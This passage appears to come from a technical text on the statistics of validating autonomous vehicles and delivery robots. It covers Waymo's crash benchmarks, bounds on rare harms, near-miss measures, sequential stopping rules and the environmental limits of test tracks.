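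Regression lets the researcher adjust for rain in millimetres and light in lux together, which would otherwise take a table with thousands of rows. But the regression equation can mislead where there are no data. If the fleet never drove in more than 10 mm of rain an hour, the equation will still predict its crash rate at 30 mm by extending the curve.

### Adjusting a randomised test

The same regression has an easier job when the maker has tossed a coin to decide which version runs. A and B then meet the same conditions on average, so the plain difference between them is already fair, and adjusting for rain and light only removes noise. If the recorded conditions explain 40% of the variance in the scores, adjustment shrinks the margin of error by about 23%. If the maker forgot to log the light, it loses some precision and nothing worse. (It should still choose the adjustments before seeing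 the results.)

When A is tested before March and B afterwards, adjustment also has to remove confounding. If the maker did not log the light, the longer summer days during B's tests will bias the result.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

The most detailed adjustment of this kind concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Its rate was also 82% lower for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% lower for crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The counts include every crash regardless of fault.

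The benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. A national average would be a poor substitute because crash rates vary widely between cities. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that drivers on surface streets in Memphis are in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston.

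Even one county is too coarse, because taxis go where the passengers are. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a study by Waymo staff, therefore divided each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres. They assigned the human crashes and miles to cells, calculated the human crash rate $\lambda_s$ in each cell $s$, and averaged those rates using Waymo's own miles $m_s$ as weights:

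$$\text{benchmark}=\frac{\sum_s m_s\lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}.$$

In San Francisco, this adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The factor was 1.21 in Los Angeles and 1.14 in the Phoenix area.

The factor also changed as the service grew. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset district, where people crash less than in the rest of the city, and the factor was below 1. It rose as the cars moved into the busy north-east. A single citywide benchmark would have overstated Waymo's safety relative to human drivers at first and understated it later.

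Time of day was harder to adjust for because the traffic counts were annual averages. Chen and colleagues found hourly data only for San Francisco, from 2016, and had to adjust for place and time separately. About 40% of Waymo's miles in the city fell between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% of human miles, and adjusting for this difference raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes by 7%.

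In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later adjusted for both place and time, using hourly traffic data and 127 million Waymo miles. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2 to 6 times the overall average. People driving at Waymo's places and times would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population, depending on crash type. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 77% to 88%).

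### Crashes that nobody reported

Companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and until June 2025 the rules covered even trivial damage. Human drivers often don't report crashes, and by a federal estimate, the police never hear about 32% of those that cause injuries. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower. The airbag figures have no such correction and still show an 82% reduction, so under-reporting can't explain most of the gap.

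In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced the driverless crash counts and left the human ones unadjusted. They read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's fame. They counted every "maybe" as a yes. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

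The human total covers a different mix of cities from Waymo's miles, but reweighting the study's city rates to Waymo's mix changes the result only from 68% to 67%. The choice of area matters much more. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of 1.56 was 35% below the human rate of 2.40, but that human rate covers Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city. Waymo's rate would be about 81% below the reweighted county benchmark of 8.08. This comparison is rough because the years and data processing differ, but the county is the closer match to where the cars drove.

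The judgement about which crashes people would report is another weak point. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues excluded as too minor. If police were involved in the same share of Waymo's 308 excluded driverless crashes, counting those would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still about 44% below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues also found that police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they had judged clearly reportable, which they took as a sign that their method was conservative.

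The descriptions can also be incomplete. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to make similar judgements for all operators of driverless cars. Of 512 crashes for which the federal form named a police agency, the model classified 240 as not reportable. In 237 of those 240, the company's description did not mention the police.

Whether a vehicle was towed is a more objective test of severity, but it can overstate the severity of driverless cars' crashes because operators send a truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Counting all tows made reversing crashes look about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, but no reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the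 other vehicle.

### Weather and light

Much less is known about weather. Chen and colleagues report that Waymo's cars don't operate in fog, rain or blowing sand above certain thresholds, and that nobody has figures for how far people drive in such weather. The human benchmark includes crashes in dense fog, when the taxis are parked. This probably has little effect on the average crash rate. If severe weather made up 1% of human miles and tripled the crash rate (invented figures), removing it would lower the benchmark by about 2%. But reweighting can't produce a Waymo crash rate for dense fog, because Waymo's cars have no miles in those conditions.

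The effect of ordinary rain is also uncertain. Teoh and colleagues found that 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes (3%) happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes. Without the miles each group drove on wet roads, these shares can't be converted into crash rates.

According to Jang's summary, a matched study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 accidents of vehicles with automation or driver assistance with 35,113 accidents of human-driven vehicles. Accidents were less likely for the automated or assisted vehicles in most matched situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. Since the sample included driver-assistance systems, this figure doesn't apply directly to Waymo. It is still a good reason to check twilight separately, but Waymo's time bands (8 p.m. to midnight, for example) can't isolate twilight because dusk moves with the season.

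### What critics dispute

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argues that the question is unsettled and that there are better ways to make roads safer. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* takes the opposite view, partly because Waymo's crash data are public. The journalist Timothy Lee told the magazine that he couldn't think of anything obvious that Waymo should release but hadn't. He agreed that outsiders should do some of the analyses that only Waymo's researchers have done so far.

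The insurance institute's study is a partial answer. Two of its three authors had also worked with Waymo staff on Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), *RAVE Checklist*, a set of 15 recommendations for such comparisons. One recommendation is that researchers who can't remove a bias should choose the assumption that makes the automated cars look less safe.

The engineer Philip Koopman told The New Republic that "no one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet" (*Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*). Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare deaths alone. Deaths are so rare that they need a different kind of calculation.

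Critics also ask which drivers belong in the human benchmark, since the average includes drunk and distracted ones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards: Waymo's model of a sober driver who always watches the road, and Koopman's "careful and competent" driver. Waymo replies that it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. That is a fair reason to use the average, but it means the 82% figure can't show whether the cars are safer than a good driver.

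### Unrecorded causes

Driverless and human miles could still differ in ways that nobody recorded. As a rough check, the benchmark would have to be 5.6 times the true human injury rate, even after the adjustment for place, for Waymo and human drivers to have equal rates. Adjustments for place and time have mostly raised the benchmark, so an overestimate that large seems unlikely. If the benchmark were twice the true rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than that of human drivers. If B's event rate were only 20% lower than A's, the robot's maker could be less confident in the comparison, because a modest change in the crowds could produce that difference by itself.

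### Adjusting for the system's own effects

Recording more conditions can also lead a researcher to adjust for too much. Suppose B is safer than A because it slows down near people. If the maker compares only trips with the same average speed, it removes the improvement it wants to measure. Rainfall is suitable to adjust for because the software can't affect it, but speed and hard braking are results of the software. Crowding can also be a result if B chooses quieter streets.

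Empty cars are a harder case. A driverless taxi often travels with nobody inside, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. (Jang cautions that trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.)

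Whether to adjust for the number of people in the car depends on the question. Having fewer people in the car is a real benefit when counting injuries per mile, although more traffic from empty taxis could cancel it. But it distorts a comparison of how well the software drives. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag fired fell about as much as injury crashes. This is a strong reply to the concern that emptier cars explain the overall drop in injury crashes, and the 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians supports it.

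### Software that changed during the count

The 271 million miles were also driven by many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes per version for precise comparisons, and that it tests each new version separately before release. Recent versions have the most influence on the average, since more than half the miles were driven after September 2025.

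A bad update would still take a long time to show up in the average. If the injury crash rate had doubled over the last 10 million miles, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.70, and the published reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. The robot's maker should therefore log the version on every trip and plot recent results separately, even if they are noisy.

Reporting rules can change during a count too. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports, a change that Waymo (2025) noted in its data release. Anyone who counted all reported crashes across that date could mistake the resulting drop in reports for safer driving. The comparisons of injury and airbag crashes are less affected, because companies must still report those crashes.

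### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A video had also shown one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, having already halted them in California once that year. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 areas. The California restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

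The 82% figure compares crashes on surface streets only, so it doesn't conflict with the ban and couldn't have shown that the cars were ready for freeways. Freeways are safer than surface streets for human drivers, with less than half the fatal crash rate, but dealing with a closed lane full of workers is a different task from ordinary driving on either kind of road.

Including freeways in the average would not have revealed the problem either. If one mile in 10,000 runs through a closure and a car is 100 times as likely to crash there (invented figures again), the overall crash rate rises by about 1%. A car that enters a closure and hits nobody adds no crash. To reveal the problem, the company would have had to count entries into closed lanes as safety events and report the number per closure encountered.

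### Validating for snow

The published comparison can't cover snow either, because the cities in it get hardly any. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares for snow. Its cars have driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy places, including upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Engineers create extreme situations on closed courses, such as a loss of grip on ice, and use simulation for rare events and for work outside winter. The software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road, and slows the car when it detects poor grip. After validation, Waymo sets rules for when the cars may operate in local conditions.

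These are sensible steps, but the company's account includes no failure rates or pass marks for them. The road miles are also too few to be strong evidence of a low injury rate, even if there were no injury crashes. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 0.2 would be expected in 50,000 miles. For now, the case for driving in snow must depend mainly on the test track, the simulator and the rules for keeping the cars parked.

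## Bounding rare harms and deciding when to stop

To show that a car's injury rate is below the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, testers would need it to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, so a few tens of thousands of miles in snow are not enough. Testers can do the same calculation for any harm that hasn't happened yet.

### What a clean record rules out

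Let $p$ be the probability of a safety event on one trip. If the trips are independent, the probability of $n$ trips without an event is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trips, the delivery robot's maker can rule out event rates above about 1%. It can't conclude that the rate is close to zero, because a robot with an event on one trip in 150 still has a 13% chance of completing 300 trips without one. (All figures for the delivery robot in this section are invented.)

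An event during the test doesn't make the claim impossible, but the maker then needs more trips to support it:

| Event rate to rule out | Trips with no event | Trips with one event | Trips with two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

The last row applies if the event is a serious injury. Fifty robots each making 20 trips a day would need 300 days without a serious injury.

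The maker has to choose the number of trips before it starts. Suppose it restarts the count after every event and stops at the first run of 300 clean trips. A robot with a true event rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. Engineers can easily do this by accident if they make a small fix after each event and start again, because the fixes may have changed nothing.

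Clean records are also useless for ranking two good systems. If A and B each complete 300 trips without an event, either could still be much safer than the other.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

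Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate within 20% of the true rate would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to bound the injury rate at the human level. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

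People still argue about these figures. In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year calculation "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Records show that most types of airliner turned out to be safe, but a regulator has to decide whether to certify a new type before it has such a record. The assumed fleet of 100 cars was also larger than any known fleet in 2016, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016).

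Strigini's reply is convincing when the decision is whether to release a system. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to the 275 million in the first calculation, but Waymo drove them after it had permission to operate. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The formula also assumes that the system and its use stay the same throughout, which Strigini accepts is normally untrue. Strigini still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under this favourable assumption is clearly too optimistic.

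### Three rainy days

The 300 clean trips may also be badly distributed. Suppose 60 of them took place in the rain, 20 on each of three days. If those 60 trips are independent, the formula gives an upper limit of 4.9% for the event rate in rain.

At the other extreme, the day might decide everything. Perhaps the robot copes with light rain but has an event whenever the gutters overflow, and none of the three days was that wet. The maker then has three independent results, and the upper limit is

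$$1-0.05^{1/3}=63\%.$$

It could not rule out that the robot would have an event on as many as 63% of rainy days. To get that figure down to 5%, it would need 59 rainy days without an event. The truth is between the two extremes and depends on how alike the trips on one day are (the design effect again).

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) derives cautious bounds for an assessor who is not sure that the tests were independent. Such a bound protects the assessor from overconfidence, but the maker still has to test the robot on more wet days.

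### What a software update does to old evidence

Suppose all 300 clean trips used software A, and the maker now installs B. B has made no trips, but it shares most of its code with A, so A's trips should count as some evidence about B.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) used conservative Bayesian inference to seek a middle option between discarding old evidence and reusing all of it. An assessor using ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a full probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it with the test results. In the conservative version, the assessor commits to only a few statements about that distribution, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

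Their example is a driverless car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. Before testing, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 per scenario, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would.

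Old evidence about A helps only up to a point. Even if the maker knew for certain that A's event rate was below 1%, they might be only 90% confident that B is no worse than A. That would justify only 90% confidence that B's rate is below 1%, and any further confidence would have to come from testing B.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the software fixed and left updates to future work. Updates are probably harder to assess. Traffic and weather gave some support to their confidence that summer was no worse than winter, since adverse scenarios made up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving in the example. There is no comparable figure for a retrained controller, which may brake better in rain but recognise wheelchairs less reliably than before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note that engineers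 have long used the failure history of old machines to assess new ones, but that doing so with software brings its own difficulties.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that reliability may not improve steadily from one version to the next, so each version needs some testing on the road, even if earlier versions show a trend of improvement.

### Near misses as evidence of harm

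If injuries are too rare to count, the maker may have to rely on near misses. For driverless cars, *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) already listed measures of near-collisions among the proposed ways to avoid driving an infeasible number of test miles.

Traffic researchers commonly use two measures. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. *PRISA* (2026), a system for monitoring junctions with laser scanners, uses time to collision for vehicles that follow one another and a predicted form of post-encroachment time for paths that cross.

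The evidence that such measures predict harm is encouraging but limited. *PRISA* cites validation studies in which the number of conflicts in simulated traffic correlated with recorded crashes at junctions with traffic lights. A city could reasonably use that result to decide which junction to rebuild first, but the result gives much less support for comparing two versions of a robot's software, because a busy junction has more conflicts and more crashes than a quiet one, however good the driving is.

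Suppose version A averages 2,000 near misses and 2 injuries per 100,000 trips. Version B keeps further away from the people it detects, but at dusk it more often fails to detect someone. It averages 1,000 near misses and 2.5 injuries per 100,000 trips, which is half as many near misses but a quarter more injuries. Near misses and injuries could still be closely correlated across streets for each version.

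The maker therefore needs evidence that near misses and harm rise and fall together when the *software* changes. It will not have enough injuries to show this, but it may have enough minor contacts. If, over several past updates, versions with fewer near misses also had fewer contacts, a drop in near misses is better evidence that the next update is safer. The maker should also check what happened before each contact, because a contact with no near miss or braking beforehand suggests a failure that near misses can't predict.

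Some researchers go further and fit a statistical distribution to the smallest recorded gaps, then extrapolate to a gap of zero, which is a collision. This can work if collisions are near misses that went slightly worse, but not if the robot never detected the pedestrian.

Large data sets make near misses easier to find, but may not help validate them. *Ozone* (2026), a collection of traffic recordings, uses near-miss measures to label risky encounters automatically, since crashes rarely appear in the recordings. Those labels can't be used to check the measures, because the measures produced them.

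Takeovers are a weaker substitute because they depend on the supervisor as well as the robot. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues against basing safety claims on a falling trend in takeovers. It is also hard to tell which interventions were necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was needed, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The paper also shows that a log which records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. The robot's log should at least distinguish needless stops from failures to stop when needed.

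### Going out when the weather is bad

The maker can also collect events faster by testing more often in dangerous conditions and then weighting the results by share of service, as before. Let $p(x)$ be the share of service that takes place in condition $x$ and $q(x)$ its share of the test. If $y_i$ is 1 when trip $i$ has an event and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate in service is

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y_i .$$

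Statisticians call this importance sampling.

The method is popular in simulation, where a tester can create dangerous scenarios at will. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested simulated cars in overtaking manoeuvres, with other vehicles behaving dangerously more often than in real traffic. Choosing those manoeuvres requires a rough model of the car under test, and a poor model can make the method inefficient. If the model wrongly predicts that a scenario is harmless, the test will rarely include it, so a single crash there gets a huge weight. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting the results after the test, which made the evaluation about ten times faster than an earlier form of importance sampling.

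Outdoors, the tester has to wait for the weather but can prepare for it. The maker might test the next day with a probability of one half when the evening forecast gives at least a 70% chance of rain during that day's service, and one in ten otherwise. Whatever the forecast, A and B run in randomised blocks.

Suppose a year has 60 days with a wet forecast and 305 others, and the maker tests on 30 of each. The event rate is 8% on wet-forecast days and 1% on the others, so the plain average is 4.5%. Wet-forecast days are 16% of the year but 50% of the test, so their events get a weight of 0.33, while events on the other days get 1.67. The corrected rate is about 2.2%.

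The crew should go out when rain is forecast, and should keep the results even if none falls. If it waits until rain is falling, it will miss the first few minutes, when the paving is newly wet and people are running for shelter. The occasional tests on other days also matter, because forecasts miss sudden showers, which catch pedestrians without umbrellas. A wet fortnight could use up the whole budget. A limit of, say, two test days per spell of rain would spread the tests over more spells, but the weights would have to account for the limit.

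### Choosing the next condition by how much it would reveal

Testing more in bad weather assumes that the maker already knows which conditions are bad. Active selection lets the tester find out during the test. A statistical model predicts the robot's score in untested conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The tester runs the trial that should reduce the uncertainty most, updates the model and repeats.

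Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tried this with a robot arm on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table height (three levels) and the camera viewpoint (three places). They first tested every combination the arm could reach, 2,331 in all, at about a minute each, so that they could check quicker methods against the full results.

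They then simulated shorter tests by drawing up to 100 results from the full set, either all at random or with the first 30 at random and the rest by active selection. Active selection typically reached the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials, and its results were more consistent from one simulated test to the next. Random testing was still competitive, and the benefit of active selection depended on the statistical model and the selection rule.

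These savings may not carry over to tests on a pavement. Liao and colleagues kept the lighting constant and had already run every trial, so the result for any configuration their rule selected was available immediately. They also assumed that the policy behaved almost identically when they repeated a configuration. If the delivery robot has an event on 5% of wet evenings, the model could wrongly mark wet evenings as safe after one clean trip.

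The maker can't schedule a wet evening, but it can keep a ranked list of the conditions it most wants to test and choose the highest-ranked one in the forecast. It should also weight its uncertainty about each condition by how common and how harmful that condition is. Otherwise the method may use trials on a combination that the robot will meet only once a year. Because the rule doesn't choose trials at random, their plain average is not an estimate of the event rate, so the maker still needs to test on some randomly chosen days to estimate it.

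### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Suppose the maker compares A and B with an ordinary test at the 5% level, but checks the result five times as the data come in and stops as soon as it is significant. If the versions are equally safe, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%, because each check is another opportunity for a random difference to appear significant.

Sequential tests avoid this by design. Snyder and colleagues call theirs N-SCORE. Each system gets a score between 0 and 1 for every trial. The evaluator starts with an evidence total of $X_0=1$, and after each pair of trials multiplies it:

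$$X_{n}=X_{n-1}\,\bigl(1+\xi\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\bigr),$$

where $r_1$ is the score of the new system, $r_0$ is the score of the old one, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator sets before seeing the pair. Testing stops when $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, that is 20.

For the robot, a trip could score 1 if it had no safety event and 0 if it had one. With $\xi=0.5$, a pair in which only A has an event multiplies the total by 1.5, and a pair in which only B has one halves it. Pairs with the same outcome leave it unchanged. After eight pairs in B's favour and none in A's, the total would be 25.6 and the maker could stop.

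The total behaves like a gambler's money. If B is no better than A, the average of $r_1-r_0$ is zero or less, so each bet is fair or unfavourable, whatever has happened before. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only such bets can't leave with more than £1 on average, however he chooses when to stop. Suppose he stops as soon as he has £20. If he had more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, he would leave with more than £1 on average, which is impossible. So if B is no better than A, the chance that the total *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The maker can therefore check the total after every pair, stop for any reason, or continue beyond the planned end.

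The 5% is the chance of declaring B better when it isn't. The probability that B is no better once the maker has declared it the winner is different, because it also depends on how many of the maker's updates are real improvements. Snyder and colleagues write their theorem as if the 5% were this second probability.

The value of $\xi$ affects the speed of the test but not its validity. A large value makes the total rise quickly when the results favour B and fall sharply when they don't, so N-SCORE adjusts $\xi$ using the earlier trials.

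Snyder and colleagues report that sequential methods needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test of fixed size. The largest reduction came on five simulated tasks where robots earned partial credit for unfinished tasks, and N-SCORE used 598 trials instead of 2,000. On real robot arms with partial credit, it used 286 trials instead of 500, a 43% reduction. When the evaluators recorded only success or failure on the real arms, the sequential methods used 15% to 25% fewer trials.

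The percentage savings also depend on the number of trials in the fixed test, which Snyder and colleagues call arbitrary. If the original evaluators had planned 30 trials per policy and task on the real arms instead of 50, the savings would have been smaller. Two-thirds of the 598 simulated trials were for one task, on which the test never reached a decision.

For rare events, even an ideal sequential test is slow. If A has an event on 2% of trips and B on 1%, only about 3% of pairs have different outcomes, and a third of those favour A. With the best constant $\xi$, the total would typically take around 1,700 pairs to reach 20. A test using a score that varies on every trip, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian, would be much faster. But it would show only that B keeps a greater distance *on average*, and B could still have more of the worst cases.

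### Several candidates at once

Comparing four versions in pairs takes 6 comparisons, and comparing seven takes 21. If the maker tests every pair at the 5% level, it will probably get some of them wrong. The usual correction divides the permitted error equally among the pairs, so each pair needs more evidence.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces this burden. When the method settles one pair, it passes that pair's share of the permitted error to the remaining pairs. It also directs new trials towards the comparisons that most need them. The evaluator can stop at any time and receive a partial ranking, with a limit on the probability that *any* part of it is wrong.

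On data from four policies in the RoboArena project, *AnyRank* needed about half as many real trials as the usual correction to rank them all. The reduction was much smaller in a synthetic test with 20 policies and at most 500 trials each, where it used 9,075 trials instead of 9,220, though it also settled the order of seven more pairs.

A complete ranking of policies can be unreliable. With 5,106 trials of seven policies, *AnyRank* separated the two worst from the rest but could not order the other five. The Bradley–Terry methods that RoboArena uses gave a complete ranking from the same data, but each changed the order of some policies as the amount of data changed.

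An evaluator can also use simulation or other prior information to decide which comparisons to pursue first. Inaccurate prior information doesn't invalidate the ranking, which depends only on the real trials. In one test, a simulator whose results barely correlated with the real ones did little harm. A good simulator helped only slightly, reducing the number of trials on a towel-folding task from 204 to 195.

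### Stopping inside one spell of weather

All these guarantees assume independent trials from an unchanging mix of conditions (i.i.d. data), which is doubtful outdoors. Snyder and colleagues write that methods of this kind "rely crucially on i.i.d. evaluation data", and *AnyRank* makes the same assumption. Alternating the systems keeps the comparison fair on a given day, but that day's conditions may still be unrepresentative.

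Suppose the maker gives 1 point to whichever version kept further from pedestrians in each pair, and 0 to the other. On bright days B wins 80% of pairs, and on dull days it loses 80%. Half the days are bright, so neither version is better overall. With 40 pairs a day and $\xi=0.5$, a test that begins on a bright day will usually reach 20 after about 16 pairs, and the maker will declare B the winner that same day. This happens in about half of all tests, not 5%.

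In a sense, the test is correct, because B was better that day. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that can be read as assuming a fixed source of data from stricter ones that allow the source to change. But even a method that allows for change can only describe the conditions that have occurred. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives intervals for the average effect so far when the effect varies over time. After three bright days, those intervals cover only the average effect on those days.

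One remedy is to update the total once per day, using each version's average score for that day. In the example, a bright day multiplies the total by 1.3 and a dull day by 0.7. The average multiplier is 1, so the 5% limit holds again if the days are independent. B would need twelve bright days in a row to reach 20.

Updating only once per day makes the test much longer. If B won 65% of pairs every day, a test that updated after each pair could finish within two days. Updating once per day would take twelve days, even with $\xi$ at its maximum of 1. Because the total can at most double each day, a test with daily updates cannot finish in under five days, however strong the results.

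*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) develops sequential tests for data that come in groups. The analyst updates the result only after a group is complete, and the sample size is the number of groups. Trials within a group can depend on each other in any way. One version is exact but assumes normally distributed results. The other drops that assumption, but its guarantee is only approximate and improves as the number of groups grows, so relying on it after six or seven days would be risky.

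Days in the same wet week are not independent either. The maker could treat each spell of weather as one group, but might then have only 20 or 30 groups a year. A more practical approach is to keep the daily updates and require a minimum spread of conditions before anyone can declare B safer. For the delivery robot, the rule might require at least 40 days of testing that cover winter, summer and every type of route, and include ten wet days from five separate spells.

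Waiting for this spread doesn't weaken the guarantee, since the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if B is no better. But N-SCORE uses the highest total so far, so a lucky week in May would still count in December. It would be safer to require that the total be at least 20 when the test has covered all the conditions, because later wet days could then lower it.

The minimum spread still doesn't show whether B is better in the rain. To find out, the maker can keep separate totals for wet and dry days and claim an improvement in both only if both totals reach 20. Turner (2023), in *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data*, developed tests of this kind for counts in separate groups, with estimates of the smallest, average and largest effect across those groups. The smallest is the most relevant for a city that gets a lot of rain.

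The maker should not let these delays apply to stopping for harm. It can keep a second total that grows when B does worse than A, update it after every pair, and suspend B when the total reaches 5 instead of 20. The chance of suspending an update that is no worse than A is then up to 20%, but a false alarm only delays the maker. If B injures someone on the first morning, the maker should stop at once, whatever the totals are.

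## Recreating conditions on test tracks and in simulation

Ten wet days from five separate spells of rain could take most of a year to collect. The maker may prefer to make its own rain on a test track, or to run recorded trips again in a simulator, where A and B can face nearly the same conditions as often as it likes. It then has to find out whether the results would be the same on a street. (All figures for the delivery robot in this section are invented.)

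### Test tracks

On a test track, dummies take the place of pedestrians, and testers work only when the weather and light are within set limits. The current US rule for emergency braking in cars is eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (the eCFR is the US government's online code of regulations). It applies to most new cars from September 2029. The car has to warn its driver and then brake in time to avoid a dummy pedestrian or a dummy car, within these limits:

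| Condition | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Air temperature | 0 to 40 °C |
| Wind | Up to 6.7 m/s with a dummy pedestrian, 10 m/s with a dummy car |
| Light, daytime tests | 2,000 lux or more |
| Light, night tests | 0.2 lux or less |
| Low sun | No driving within 25° of the line towards or away from the sun when it is below 15° |
| Rain, fog and smoke | None |
| Surface | Dry and even, slope of 0 to 1%, friction coefficient of 1.02 |
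| Brakes before the test | 65 to 100 °C |

These limits make a failure much easier to repeat. If a car hits the dummy, engineers can change the software and repeat the test the next day with the same dummy, on a surface with the same grip. The conditions still won't be identical, because "2,000 lux or more" covers both a gloomy day and full sun, which is about 50 times brighter, so the rule requires the system to work throughout the permitted range.

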